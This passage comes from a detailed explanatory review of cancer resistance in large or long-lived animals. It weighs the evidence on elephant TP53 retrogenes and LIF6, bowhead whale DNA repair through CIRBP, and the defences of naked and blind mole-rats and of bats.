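The conclusions became more cautious between drafts. In the first preprint, Vazquez and colleagues wrote that elephants resolved Peto's paradox "at least in part" through LIF6. In the revised version of June 2018, they wrote that elephants "may have" done so, and that the gene was perhaps "permissive (though not sufficient)" for large bodies. The published paper, *A Zombie LIF Gene in Elephants Is Upregulated by TP53* (2018), still suggests that elephants reduced their cancer risk by evolving extra tumour suppressor genes. Joshua Schiffman, who helped lead the 2015 study but not this one, told National Geographic that more tests were needed to confirm the finding.

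### Did natural selection favour the extra copies?

Nunney (2022) argues in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53* that most of the TP53 retrogenes spread by genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene is. On this account, the elephant's 19 retrogenes would mostly be harmless but useless.

Nunney's main evidence is the state of the genes. By comparing the deletions they share, Nunney worked out that the original retrogene was already broken before it first duplicated in elephants. Only its first 157 amino acids still matched p53, out of 390. Elephants therefore never had 20 complete TP53 genes. Today, 14 of the 19 retrogenes match p53 for 88 amino acids or fewer. (These are not the same 14 that Sulak and colleagues counted as able to encode a protein, because a gene can encode a protein that no longer resembles p53.)

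Selection on a gene usually also affects the ratio of mutations that change an amino acid to those that leave the protein the same, adjusted for how often each can occur. In a useful gene, selection removes many of the mutations that change an amino acid, so the ratio falls well below 1. The ratio rises above 1 when selection favours changes to the protein, and stays close to 1 in a dead gene. Nunney found a ratio of 1.20 for the 88 amino acids that might still matter, and 0.90 for the part of the retrogenes that has certainly been dead throughout elephant evolution. Neither is significantly different from 1.

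Nunney also showed that chance could produce this many copies. If each retrogene has about a one-in-a-million probability of duplicating per generation, and a generation lasts 25 years, one copy would grow to about 16 in 60 million years. The growth speeds up because every new copy can duplicate too. Sulak and colleagues had pointed out that the number of copies rose as elephants became larger, but both would rise over time even if they were unrelated. The African forest elephant became smaller after separating from the bush elephant, yet Tollis and colleagues estimate that it has 21 to 24 TP53 copies.

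Tollis and colleagues, however, found less variation between living elephants in the TP53 copies than in DNA that is probably not under selection, which suggests that the copies have a function. Nunney replies that their analysis covered only 62% of the sequence and omitted most of the part that still matches p53. Tollis and colleagues also mention that gene conversion, in which one copy overwrites another, could explain the low variation by keeping the copies alike. Nunney's analysis seems more informative because it compares the part of the sequence that could work with a part that cannot.

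Even if some retrogenes strengthen p53, they may protect less than extra tumour suppressor genes normally would. If elephants had two complete TP53 genes that worked separately, a cell would have to lose both copies of each, which takes four hits instead of two. But a retrogene that only supports normal p53 becomes useless once the cell loses normal p53, so it doesn't increase the number of hits needed. The same is true of LIF6, which needs p53 to switch it on. In the 2023 experiments, however, the protein from retrogene 12 killed cancer cells that had no p53. If it also does this in elephants, it could be a separate barrier to cancer.

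Nunney also calculated how much protection elephants need, starting from an ancestor like the rock hyrax and using the multistage formula with the length of reproductive life in place of lifespan.

| Cancer (hits needed in the ancestor) | Elephant: extra hits | Elephant: cut in mutation rate | Person: extra hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal (4) | 3.6 | 36-fold | 2.3 |
| Liver (2) | 1.1 | 217-fold | 0.6 |
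| Oesophageal (3) | 2.2 | 65-fold | 1.6 |

Because it takes two hits to disable a tumour suppressor gene, one or two extra genes would be enough for an elephant. That is far fewer than the 19 extra copies of TP53 it has, and only slightly more than a person would need starting from the same ancestor. The calculation also makes it unlikely that apoptosis alone provides the protection. Even if the elephant's stronger apoptotic response halved the mutation rate, that would be a small part of the 36-fold cut required.

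Nunney accepts that selection may have favoured one or a few retrogenes, such as number 12, and Sulak and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the overall increase in copies may have been neutral. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. The experiments address what one gene does now, while Nunney's evidence is mostly about why elephants have 19 extra copies. The evidence of selection is stronger for LIF6. Vazquez and colleagues found that selection on it had intensified (p = 0.03), while the other LIF duplicates showed the relaxed selection expected of genes that no longer function. *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*, from 2025, still presents the 19 extra TP53 copies as a striking example of a genetic novelty that contributes to cancer resistance.

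### Protecting sperm from heat

In 2023 the zoologist Fritz Vollrath proposed that the retrogenes evolved to protect sperm, and that any resistance to cancer is a by-product. Most male mammals make sperm a few degrees below body temperature, in testicles that hang outside the body. An elephant's testicles are inside its body, and a very large animal in a hot climate has trouble getting rid of heat. Heat can damage the DNA of developing sperm cells, and extra p53 might help by removing damaged cells.

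Extra p53 genes can reduce male fertility in mice. Sulak and colleagues describe mice whose extra copies were controlled by an artificial switch. Males with 15 extra copies were almost infertile because most of their developing sperm cells died by apoptosis. Males with two had reduced fertility and misshapen sperm, and those with one were fertile. Other mice, with one or two extra copies under the gene's normal control, were fertile, resisted tumours and aged normally. All these mice made full-length p53, so they are a poor guide to what the shortened elephant proteins do.

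Hyraxes also have internal testicles but only one TP53 retrogene. This counts against the sperm proposal, although a hyrax is small and loses heat easily. Nunney's evidence is a bigger problem, because drift would explain the number of copies without any benefit to sperm or cancer resistance. The proposal could be tested by checking whether the retrogenes are active in elephant testicles. Sulak and colleagues looked in skin, fat, placenta and blood, but not testicles.

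### From cells in a dish to living elephants

All the experiments on the elephant genes used cultured cells, mostly skin and blood cells from a few elephants, or human and rodent cells carrying an elephant gene. An introduced gene may produce far more protein than an elephant ever makes. Vazquez and colleagues found only about 0.3 LIF6 transcripts per million in undamaged elephant skin cells. Most human cancers begin in tissues such as the lining of the gut, which these experiments did not include.

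None of the experiments measured whether the genes prevent tumours. Researchers could give a mouse retrogene 12 or LIF6 and count its tumours, or at least check whether its cells resist becoming cancerous. The tumour-resistant mice with extra p53 come closest to such a test, but they carried the complete mouse gene. Preston and colleagues say they used human cells for lack of long-lived elephant cell lines and of antibodies that reliably recognise elephant proteins. Their group also has an interest in the outcome, since in 2015 Abegglen and Schiffman reported a pending patent on using elephant TP53 against cancer.

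Other defences could account for much of the elephant's protection. Abegglen told Science News, in *A resurrected gene may protect elephants from cancer*, that she was fascinated that "it's not one mechanism". *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions*, a 2024 preprint, identifies 496 genes with signs of positive selection in the elephant lineage, about 4% of those tested. It also cites evidence that elephant cells repair DNA faster than those of smaller species and are hard to make divide indefinitely in the laboratory. Tollis and colleagues found that the DNA around FANCL, a DNA repair gene, has changed unusually rapidly in both African and Asian elephants. Better repair could lower elephants' mutation rate without killing any cells, but the radiation experiments on blood cells found no difference in repair between elephants and people.

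## DNA repair in the bowhead whale and other whale defences

The bowhead whale seems to resist cancer in a different way from the elephant. Its cells repair broken DNA better than human cells do and collect fewer mutations, but they are no more likely to self-destruct after DNA damage. Most of the evidence comes from one large study of cultured cells, and nobody knows how often bowheads get cancer.

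### A lifespan of 200 years and few cancer records

The bowhead lives in Arctic and sub-Arctic waters and can weigh more than 80 tonnes. Iñupiat hunters in northern Alaska have long believed that bowheads live two human lifetimes. The New York Times (2025) reports that some whales caught in the late 1900s had harpoon points from the mid-1800s in their blubber, so they were probably more than 100 years old.

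Researchers can also estimate a whale's age from the lens of its eye. The proteins at the core of the lens form early in life and are never replaced. One of their building blocks, aspartic acid, slowly changes into its mirror-image form, so the proportion of the two forms indicates the whale's age. *Insights into the Evolution of Longevity from the Bowhead Whale Genome* (Keane, Semeiks and colleagues, 2015) cites one whale with an estimated age of 211 years and a standard error of 35, which gives a 95% range of about 140 to 280 years. Even the low end of that range exceeds the longest recorded human life, 122 years.

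The cancer records are much weaker. Keane and colleagues write that bowheads have very little disease until an advanced age, but give no cancer rate. Scientists get most of their bowhead tissue from hunted whales, which die before any disease can kill them, and a small tumour is easy to miss in an 80-tonne body. Whales can get cancer, as Caulin and Maley's figures for belugas show.

The better evidence for protection is how long bowheads live. An 80-tonne whale has about 1,100 times as many cells as a 70 kg person, and it lives 200 years compared with the person's 90. If cancer needed five hits in both species and hits arrived at the same yearly rate, the whale would get about 62,000 times as many cancers. To close this gap, hits would have to arrive at about one-ninth the rate in the whale, or its cells would have to need more hits to become cancerous.

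### Whale cells need fewer hits than human cells

Vera Gorbunova and Andrei Seluanov, the biologists who led the main study of bowhead cells, first suspected that a whale cell needs extra hits to become cancerous. In the University of Rochester's *Bowhead whales' secret to long life may lie in a protein*, Gorbunova recalls guessing six or seven. Testing this required living cells, so the tissue could not be frozen. Their students waited in Alaska for Iñupiat whalers to land a bowhead, packed pieces of skin and lung in ice, and flew them to Rochester. The team grew fibroblasts from six adult whales, three of each sex.

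Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale*, then introduced hits into these cells one combination at a time. Normal fibroblasts grow only when attached to a surface, but cancerous ones can form colonies suspended in soft agar, a kind of jelly, so they checked for such colonies after four weeks. They also injected the altered cells under the skin of mice with weak immune systems to see whether tumours grew.

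Earlier work had found that mouse fibroblasts need two changes to become cancerous, the loss of p53 and the activation of Ras, a protein that drives growth. Human fibroblasts need five. They must also lose Rb and PP2A, another protein that restrains growth, and gain telomerase. Whale fibroblasts needed only four, becoming cancerous with PP2A intact. Firsanov and colleagues first disabled p53 and Rb with a viral protein, then got the same result by deleting the genes for both.

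Needing fewer hits makes the whale's resistance to cancer harder to explain. If whale cells need four hits and human cells need five, a calculation based on the 2.4% figure in Calabrese and Shibata's colon model implies that hits would have to arrive about 33 times more slowly in the whale, rather than nine times.

The result is also evidence against Nunney's view that large, long-lived animals are protected mainly because their cells need more hits to become cancerous. It doesn't rule that view out, because Firsanov and colleagues tested only fibroblasts, not the tissues in which most human cancers begin, and cells in a living body may need a different number of hits.

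### Fewer mutations and better repair

Firsanov and colleagues next tested whether whale cells collect fewer mutations by sequencing the tumours that had grown in the mice and comparing them with the cells they came from. The whale tumours had fewer single-letter changes, fewer small insertions and deletions, and far fewer rearrangements of more than 500,000 letters. But the comparison involved nine whale tumours, two human tumours and one mouse tumour. All grew from engineered cells, so they are weak evidence about natural whale cancers. A tumour's mutation count also depends on how many times its cells have divided.

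A better-controlled test used ENU, a chemical that causes mutations, on 28 cell lines from four species. Whale cells gained the fewest mutations and mouse cells the most, with cow and human cells in between. In another test, Firsanov and colleagues treated human and whale cells with one of three chemicals or radiation, then counted the cells in which the HPRT gene had stopped working. Whale cells again had fewer mutations, although two of the four treatments involved only two cell lines per species.

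The largest differences in repair were in double-strand breaks, where both strands of the DNA snap. A cell can mend such a break by end joining, which sticks the ends back together and often loses some letters, or by homologous recombination, which uses an intact copy of the sequence as a template. Firsanov and colleagues gave cells a gene, cut it, and looked for the glow that the gene produces only after the cell mends the cut. Whale cells used both methods more often than mouse, cow or human cells. After a dose of radiation, fewer whale cells had micronuclei, which are stray pieces of chromosome outside the main nucleus.

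To measure repair accuracy, Firsanov and colleagues cut the same site in the *PTEN* gene in mouse, cow, human and bowhead whale cells and sequenced the results. Most of the mouse, cow and human copies had deletions. Whale cells had the highest share of unchanged copies and the fewest large deletions. Some unchanged copies may never have been cut, but cutting was about equally efficient in every species, so this probably doesn't explain the difference.

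Better break repair is also associated with long life in other mammals. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* reports that, among 20 rodent species, both kinds of break repair were more efficient in the longer-lived species.

### CIRBP, a protein that cells make in the cold

Firsanov and colleagues compared the amounts of repair proteins across species and found unusually high levels of cold-inducible RNA-binding protein (CIRBP), which cells make more of when they cool down, in bowhead whale cells. Gorbunova puts its level in bowheads at 100 times that in other mammals. CIRBP was also abundant in humpback whale cells and moderately common in dolphin cells, but almost undetectable in the other species.

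The bowhead protein differs from the human one by only five amino acids. When Firsanov and colleagues made those five changes to the human version, cells produced more of it, but still less than they did of the whale version. Other differences in the whale gene, which don't change the protein, probably make the protein easier for cells to produce.

Adding the whale CIRBP gene to human cells increased both kinds of break repair, and The New York Times reports that the repair rate doubled. Reducing CIRBP in whale cells decreased both kinds and led to more deletions. These experiments are good evidence that CIRBP contributes to the whale's DNA repair. In a test tube, the protein protected the ends of broken DNA from an enzyme that digests them and helped other proteins join the ends, but how it works in a living cell is still unclear.

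The effect on accuracy was smaller. After a cut in *PTEN*, the share of unchanged copies in human cells rose from 31% to 35% with whale CIRBP. The p-value was 0.047, uncorrected for the seven kinds of outcome that Firsanov and colleagues compared. These results also don't show that whale cells collect hits close to 33 times more slowly than human cells. Other repair proteins are more abundant in whales, and slower cell division in a living whale might account for part of the difference.

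Firsanov and colleagues also added whale CIRBP to human cells that already had all five hits. The cells formed colonies later, and tumours grew more slowly in mice. This is the study's closest test of whether CIRBP prevents cancer, but the cells were already cancerous, so it shows only that the protein can slow a tumour's growth.

In fruit flies, extra CIRBP lengthened life and improved survival after a lethal dose of X-rays:

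| Protein added | Risk of death during normal ageing | Risk of death after X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Human CIRBP | 27% lower | 86% lower |
| Bowhead CIRBP | 25% lower | 50% lower |

The human protein worked at least as well as the whale one, so the amount of protein probably matters more than the whale's changes to it. The effect of whale CIRBP on normal lifespan was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the experiment measured survival, not tumours. Gorbunova and Seluanov's team has since engineered mice that make extra CIRBP. Gorbunova told The New York Times in October 2025 that the change had not killed them, but the team still had to measure how long they live.

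### Could cold explain the difference?

Firsanov and colleagues grew bowhead cells at 33°C, close to the whale's core temperature of 33.8°C, and all the other cells at 37°C. Human cells also made more CIRBP and did more end joining when the researchers cooled them to 33°C, so some of the whale cells' advantage may have come from the lower temperature.

Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because the humpback cells had plenty of CIRBP at 37°C, and the whale gene improved repair in human cells. But a living bowhead is cooler than a person, so if cold improves repair, the whale's lower body temperature may be part of its protection.

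Firsanov and colleagues speculate that baleen whales (the group that includes bowheads and humpbacks) evolved high levels of CIRBP to cope with cold water, and that the protein later came to protect their DNA. Humpbacks also have a lot of CIRBP but don't live as long as bowheads. The protein therefore seems more likely to be a defence that large whales share than the reason bowheads outlive the others, although the New York Times suggests that it helps to explain the difference.

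### Clues from whale genomes

Before anyone had tested DNA repair in bowhead cells, Keane and colleagues looked for defences in the whale's genome. They sequenced the genome of a female bowhead and compared its genes with those of other mammals, including the minke whale, a much smaller relative that lives about 50 years. They found an unusual number of bowhead-only changes in the repair gene *ERCC1* and a second copy of *PCNA*, a gene involved in copying and repairing DNA. Both copies of *PCNA* were active in muscle, kidney, retina and testis, and one had four changes found only in bowheads.

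These are sequence patterns, which can suggest that a gene matters but not what its changes do. They can also be errors. Keane and colleagues' first search found 575 gene families that seemed to have expanded in bowheads, but only 41 remained after a stricter filter. Another review, *Beyond the Lab*, mentions an unusual variant of the repair gene *NEIL1*. Firsanov and colleagues' experiments provide a rough check on some of these clues:

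| Type of repair | Clue in the bowhead genome | Result in bowhead cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide excision (bulky damage, as from ultraviolet light) | Changes in *ERCC1* | Similar to human cells |
| Base excision (small damage to single letters) | Variant of *NEIL1* | Slightly better than human cells, but not significantly |
| Mismatch (copying errors) | Second copy of *PCNA* | Better than human, cow and mouse cells |

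Of the genetic clues, only the duplication of *PCNA* matches a clear improvement in DNA repair, but no experiment shows that the second copy is responsible. Firsanov and colleagues found that several other mismatch repair genes were more active in whale cells.

Bowheads also have an extra copy of *CDKN2C*, a gene that slows cell division. In a 2022 preprint, Juan Manuel Vazquez, Kraft and Lynch linked this copy to changes in the cell cycle. This is closer to evidence of function than a sequence pattern alone, but it does not show that the gene prevents tumours.

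Tollis and colleagues published the humpback whale's genome in 2019. They compared it with those of other whales and dolphins and found signs of selection on genes that control cell division, as well as duplicated stretches of DNA containing genes involved in apoptosis. These findings are sequence patterns, and the only functional finding in humpbacks described here is the high level of CIRBP in their cells. Paniagua and Joyce (2026) note in *Insights into a long life without cancer* that none of the whale genomes has the elephant's extra copies of TP53.

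### Repairing cells or killing them

Firsanov and colleagues found that undamaged bowhead cells had lower p53 activity than human cells, and that bowhead cells showed no more apoptosis than human cells after DNA damage. Most whale fibroblasts survived 10 or 20 gray of radiation but permanently stopped dividing. Elephant cells, by contrast, die more readily than human ones, and 2 gray was enough to kill many elephant blood cells.

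Killing damaged cells and repairing their DNA both reduce the rate at which surviving cells gain cancer-causing mutations. But when cells die, others must divide to replace them, which creates new chances for mutations and may eventually wear out the tissue. Firsanov and colleagues argue that repair avoids this loss of cells, which would matter more to an animal that lives for 200 years.

Firsanov and colleagues suggest that accurate DNA repair is not more common among mammals because short-lived species gain little from it, as few individuals survive long enough to benefit. Accurate repair might also have a disadvantage, because fewer mutations would leave a species with less variation for natural selection to act on. But their paper cites a study of whale families in which baleen whales passed on new mutations to their young about as often as primates do, so a species may be able to protect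 its body cells without lowering the mutation rate in its eggs and sperm.

Bowhead whales and elephants may differ less in their cancer defences than they appear to. Firsanov and colleagues didn't test elephant cells, and the elephant studies used different cells, doses and measurements. The evidence on whether elephant cells also repair DNA unusually well is mixed, so elephants may rely on both repairing DNA and killing damaged cells.

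## How mole-rats, other rodents and bats resist cancer

Elephants and whales are both large and long-lived, so their defences could be a response to either trait. Small animals with long lives help separate the effects of size and lifespan. The naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa, weighs 30–35 g, about as much as a house mouse. *The three dimensions of somatic evolution* gives its lifespan as more than 30 years, compared with two or three for the mouse.

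A naked mole-rat has about as many cells as a mouse, so it only needs to offset its longer lifespan. *Long-lived cancer-resistant rodents as new model species for cancer research* (Azpurua and Seluanov, 2013) gives its maximum lifespan as 32 years. Its cells would therefore have to acquire hits about 11 times more slowly than those of a mouse that lives three years. At the mouse's rate, it would get 114 times as many cancers as the mouse if cancer took two hits, and 1.5 million times as many if it took six.

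### Large rodents switch off telomerase

Andrei Seluanov, Vera Gorbunova and colleagues measured telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, in tissues from 15 rodent species. Nunney reports that the two largest, the capybara and the beaver, had almost no telomerase activity, while all the small species had plenty. The capybara and beaver are only distantly related, so each lineage must have evolved low telomerase activity separately. Telomerase activity did not depend on a species' lifespan.

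*Linking telomere dynamics to evolution, life history and environmental change* describes a later comparison of more than 60 mammal species that also found less telomerase in larger species. Telomere length was related to lifespan rather than body size, with shorter telomeres in longer-lived species. According to Athar, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *Limited cell-autonomous anticancer mechanisms in long-lived bats*, mammals switch off telomerase above a body mass of about 5–10 kg.

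Cells without telomerase can divide only a limited number of times, so a tumour needs an extra change to switch the enzyme back on. *TERT promoter alterations could provide a solution for Peto's paradox in rodents* proposes that larger rodents lost telomerase activity through changes in the promoter of TERT, the gene for the enzyme's main protein.

Small animals may have kept telomerase because a tumour could kill them before shortening telomeres stopped its cells from dividing. One cell can produce a gram of tumour, roughly a billion cells, in 30 rounds of division, and a tumour of a few grams can kill a mouse. Human fibroblasts can divide about 50 times before their telomeres stop them. A tumour must grow much larger to kill a beaver, which takes more rounds of division, especially since many of its cells die along the way.

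Switching off telomerase is probably not enough to protect a capybara from cancer. A 50 kg animal has about 2,000 times as many cells as a 25 g mouse. The extra hit needed to turn telomerase back on would offset this only if no more than one cell line in 2,000 carried it by the end of the animal's life. At the rate in Calabrese and Shibata's model of the human colon, about one line in 370 would carry it after only ten years.

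Fibroblasts from larger rodents generally seem to need more hits to become cancerous. Athar and colleagues report that it takes two hits in the mouse, three in the chinchilla and porcupine, four in the naked mole-rat and five in the beaver, the same number as in people.

Body size alone does not explain how many hits a rodent's cells need to become cancerous, since naked mole-rat cells need more than those of the much larger porcupine. Seluanov's group also found that, among rodents that keep telomerase active, cells from longer-lived species grow more slowly in culture, whatever the animal's size. They concluded that long-lived small rodents use different defences from large ones.

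### Are naked mole-rats cancer-proof?

Naked mole-rats became famous as animals that do not get cancer. Azpurua and Seluanov wrote in 2013 that laboratories housing thousands of them had seen no tumours. Among laboratory mice that reach old age, 50–90% die of cancer, although inbreeding may be part of the reason.

Naked mole-rats do get cancer, despite claims that they never do. In 2016 Martha Delaney and colleagues reported tumours in two zoo animals. *From humans to hydra* describes a later report of four cases at Disney's Animal Kingdom in Florida, in a colony descended from a single pair. Inbreeding might have caused these tumours, but naked mole-rats can also inbreed in the wild. *Beyond the Lab* says that several hundred autopsies of captive animals found no spontaneous tumours, but it lists a T-cell lymphoma, which is a cancer, among the abnormalities found.

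Buffenstein, Amoroso and colleagues (2021), in *The naked truth*, reviewed 28 disputed claims about naked mole-rats, including the one about cancer. They accept the reported cancers but conclude that tumours are extremely rare in the species compared with mammals of similar size, and even with people. This seems right, because several hundred autopsies would have found far more than a handful of tumours if naked mole-rats got cancer as often as laboratory mice. But the exact rate is unknown because few captive animals have reached old age, and more cancers may appear as the rest age.

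### Early contact inhibition and hyaluronan

Normal cells in a dish stop dividing when they become crowded. In 2009 Seluanov's group reported that naked mole-rat fibroblasts stop at a much lower density than those of other rodents, and called this early contact inhibition. It would limit how much a cell with a cancerous mutation could multiply.

In 2013 Xiao Tian and others in the same laboratory traced the effect to hyaluronan, a long sugar chain that fills the space between cells. According to *Utilisation of High Molecular Weight and Ultra-High Molecular Weight Hyaluronan*, naked mole-rat fibroblasts release chains of 6–12 million daltons (a unit of molecular mass), compared with 0.5–3 million in mice and 0.5–2 million in people. *From Churchill to Elephants* explains the proposed chain of events:

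1. Hyaluronan binds to CD44, a protein on the cell surface.
2. The signal from CD44 raises the activity of p16, a tumour suppressor protein.
3. The p16 protein stops the cell from dividing.

When researchers broke down the hyaluronan, the cells grew to normal densities (Bohaumilitzky, Huber and colleagues, 2017, *A Trickster in Disguise*).

In the most direct test of whether hyaluronan protects a whole animal, Gorbunova and Seluanov's team gave mice the naked mole-rat version of *HAS2*, a gene for an enzyme that makes it. The mice made more hyaluronan, lived longer and had less cancer than ordinary mice. This is good evidence that extra hyaluronan can reduce cancer in a living mammal, which nobody has shown for the elephant's TP53 retrogenes. *From Churchill to Elephants* calls the result the final confirmation of hyaluronan's role, but it does not show how much of the naked mole-rat's own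 resistance comes from hyaluronan, and the mice still got cancer.

Other findings weaken the link between hyaluronan and early contact inhibition. In the 2013 experiments, fibroblasts of the blind mole-rat, another long-lived burrowing rodent, had even more long-chain hyaluronan. Yet *Pronounced cancer resistance in a subterranean rodent, the blind mole-rat, Spalax* reports that these cells grow until they cover the dish. Buffenstein and colleagues add that the measured size of hyaluronan varies with the extraction method, though the naked mole-rat's is still larger than that of several other mammals. They also note that naked mole-rat cells can grow to high density, with no sign of contact inhibition, if researchers change the culture medium daily.

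### Do naked mole-rat cells resist becoming cancerous?

To make cells cancerous, researchers often add an overactive Ras gene and a viral protein called large T, which disables both p53 and Rb. These three hits reliably transform mouse fibroblasts, but Azpurua and Seluanov describe two studies in which they failed to transform naked mole-rat fibroblasts. In the 2009 study, the cells became cancerous only after gaining further mutations in culture, which disrupted p16 and removed early contact inhibition. In a 2010 study by Liang and colleagues, the cells formed tumours in mice with weak immune systems only if they also received the human telomerase gene. Naked mole-rat cells already have active telomerase, so the added gene may have worked through its other effects on growth.

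In 2020, however, Walid Khaled, Ewan St John Smith and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported that Ras and large T did transform cells from several naked mole-rat tissues, and that the cells formed tumours in mice. Gorbunova and Seluanov's group published a reply defending its findings. The 2024 paper *Experimental evidence for cancer resistance in a bat species* still presents the resistance of naked mole-rat cells as established.

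The review by Buffenstein and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of this dispute, describes the claim that early contact inhibition prevents cancer as partly an oversimplification and partly an earlier conclusion that scientists have since revised. The fibroblasts appear to resist transformation under some laboratory conditions but not others.

The dispute is only over whether naked mole-rat cells need four hits or three. A mouse cell needs two, overactive Ras and the loss of either p53 or Rb. According to the multistage formula, if hits arrived at the rate in the human colon model, a naked mole-rat needing three hits would have about the same cancer risk as a mouse needing two, and one needing four would have about a hundredth of that risk.

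But mouse cells may acquire hits about 14 times faster than human cells, if they mutate more at each division and also divide more often. At the mouse rate, the naked mole-rat would have 14 times the mouse's risk if cancer required three hits, and 1.7 times if it required four. Its actual risk is far lower than the mouse's. Requiring extra hits would therefore explain its low risk only if its cells also acquired hits more slowly than mouse cells do.

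### A changed repair protein

Better DNA repair is one way to slow the arrival of hits. Chen (2025), in *A cGAS-mediated mechanism in naked mole-rats potentiates DNA repair and delays aging*, studied cGAS, a protein that detects DNA in the wrong part of a cell and affects how the cell repairs broken DNA. In people and mice, cGAS suppresses homologous recombination, the more accurate way of repairing a break. Fight Aging!'s *Introducing Naked Mole Rat cGAS Into Mice and Flies* reports the finding that naked mole-rat cGAS increases this repair instead.

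The difference comes from four amino acid changes. After DNA damage, they reduce the tagging of naked mole-rat cGAS with ubiquitin, a small protein that cells attach to other proteins to control them. Introducing naked mole-rat cGAS into other animals also slowed the ageing of their cells and organs, and this effect depended on the same four amino acids.

In Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Explore the Mysterious Lives and Longevity Superpowers of Naked Mole Rats*, Gabriel Balmus, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not take part in the work, compared the protein to a Lego piece with a few connectors flipped. Chen's main results concern DNA repair, ageing and lifespan, so the effect on cancer is still an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the bowhead whale also repairs broken DNA unusually well, though through a different protein.

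### Blind mole-rats and mass cell death

The blind mole-rat lives up to 21 years, and *Pronounced cancer resistance in a subterranean rodent* reports that it resists cancer both as a living animal and in experiments on its cells. It is more closely related to the mouse than to the naked mole-rat. It is also solitary and genetically varied, while naked mole-rats live in colonies and are often inbred.

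In a 2012 study, Gorbunova, Seluanov and colleagues found that blind mole-rat fibroblasts grow normally for several rounds of division and then die almost all at once. The dying cells still had active telomerase and long telomeres, so a lack of telomerase was not the cause. Because the deaths were synchronised, the researchers suspected the cells were releasing something that became lethal as it built up. They moved fluid from cultures about to die onto fresh blind mole-rat cells, which soon died too.

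The substance was interferon beta, a signalling protein that cells normally release when a virus infects them. The fluid also killed mouse cells, but not human ones, possibly because the human receptor for interferon beta has a different structure.

When blind mole-rat cells overgrow, they die by necrosis, in which they break apart, rather than by the orderly process of apoptosis. Tollis and colleagues note that this destroys both the overgrowing cells and their neighbours. Such a defence could remove a whole patch of mutated cells, including those whose own controls have failed. It might also explain how the species resists cancer despite a change in its p53 that helps it cope with low oxygen underground but makes the protein worse at triggering apoptosis. Researchers had to disable both p53 and Rb to prevent the mass death, so either one can sustain the defence.

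In 2021 the same group proposed that transposable elements, or jumping genes, trigger the response. Blind mole-rat cells make little of the enzyme that copies methylation marks onto new DNA. When the cells multiply too much, they lose the marks that keep jumping genes inactive. The active jumping genes then produce RNA-DNA hybrids outside the nucleus. cGAS detects these hybrids, and the cell responds as it would to a virus. Athar and colleagues include this response among the known anticancer adaptations of long-lived animals.

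Jumping genes are usually harmful, and *Recent Non-LTR Retrotransposon Activity Predicts Cancer Prevalence in Mammals* links their recent activity in a species' genome to how common cancer is in that species. In the blind mole-rat, however, their activity appears to kill cells before they can form a tumour. The evidence for these cell deaths comes mainly from cultures, where cells are far more crowded than in healthy tissue. Necrosis on that scale would harm a living animal, so any such response in the body must be much more local.

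### Bat cells become cancerous easily

Bats are an even better test of the effect of lifespan apart from body size. According to Athar and colleagues, bats live on average 3.5 times as long as expected for their size. *Molecular evolution of animal aging* notes that 18 of the 19 mammal species that live longer than people relative to their size are bats.

Researchers have found few tumours in bats, but records are limited. *Cutaneous Plasmacytoma with Systemic Metastases in a Cape Serotine Bat* cites a study that found only five cases among captive male Egyptian fruit bats between 2004 and 2014, and a survey of more than ten species that found none. *Characterization of spontaneous gross and histologic findings in free-ranging Egyptian rousettes* (2026) reports no tumours in wild bats of the same species from Uganda. Wild bats of unknown age reveal little about cancer in old age, but no survey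 suggests that cancer is common in bats.

Athar and colleagues expected bat cells to be hard to make cancerous. They gave wing fibroblasts from three bat species an overactive Ras gene and a version of large T that disables only p53 or only Rb. With either version, the cells formed colonies in soft agar and tumours in mice with weak immune systems. The bat cells therefore needed only two hits to become cancerous, the same as mouse cells.

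| Animal | Body weight | Maximum lifespan | Hits needed by fibroblasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse | 20–30 g | about 3 years | 2 |
| Big brown bat | under 40 g | 19 years | 2 |
| Little brown bat | under 40 g | 34 years | 2 |
| Naked mole-rat | 30–35 g | 32 years | 3 or 4 (disputed) |

If the little brown bat acquired hits as fast as the mouse, it would get about 128 times as many cancers. Bat cells also have active telomerase, as expected for animals of their size, and in culture they kept dividing without entering senescence. Kidney cells from the big brown bat also became cancerous easily, so the result may not be limited to fibroblasts, though that test used all three hits.

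*Experimental evidence for cancer resistance in a bat species* reports tests on fibroblasts from seven Asian species, in which cells of the big-footed bat resisted transformation. Athar and colleagues interpret the same study differently, saying that cells from all seven species became cancerous but those of the big-footed bat then grew more slowly. Under either interpretation, most bat species lack the extra barriers found in beaver or human cells.

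### What might protect bats

Athar and colleagues found a likely cellular defence against cancer in bats. In undamaged cells, p53 was at least four times as active in little brown and big brown bats as in humans or mice, and about 1.5 to 2 times as active in two other bat species. After high doses of radiation, cells from most of the bats were more likely to undergo apoptosis than human or mouse cells.

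The little brown bat also has seven copies of TP53, of which five are short retrogenes, as in elephants, and two are full-length. This could be more useful than the elephant's arrangement, because losing all p53 would take four hits if both full-length genes work. The transformation experiments could not detect this benefit, because large T disables all of a cell's p53 at once. However, cells with working p53 still became cancerous when Athar and colleagues disabled Rb and activated Ras, so extra p53 does not block every route to cancer. Nobody has shown that the second full-length copy is responsible for the higher p53 activity.

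*Insights into longevity and virus-driven adaptation from Myotis bat genomes* (Vazquez, Lauterbur and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence of a stronger response to DNA damage. The paper covers *Myotis*, a group of small bats whose maximum lifespans range from 7 to 42 years. The lineages with the largest increases in lifespan tended to have more signs of natural selection on genes in cancer-related pathways. In the little brown bat, 35 of the 65 genes in one pathway for homologous recombination showed such signs.

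Vazquez and colleagues then exposed skin cells from five bat species to a drug that breaks DNA. At low doses, only cells from the little brown bat became less viable, and at high doses its cells had the most apoptosis. The researchers compare this response to that of other long-lived animals, including bowhead whales, which are supposedly better at clearing damaged cells through apoptosis. But in the whale experiments, bowhead cells were no more likely to die than human cells.

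Many of the genes that responded to the drug also encode proteins that interact with DNA viruses. Vazquez and colleagues suggest that bats' adaptation to viruses improved their response to DNA damage as a side effect. The overlap is much larger than expected by chance, but it does not show whether the adaptation to viruses came before the improved response to DNA damage.

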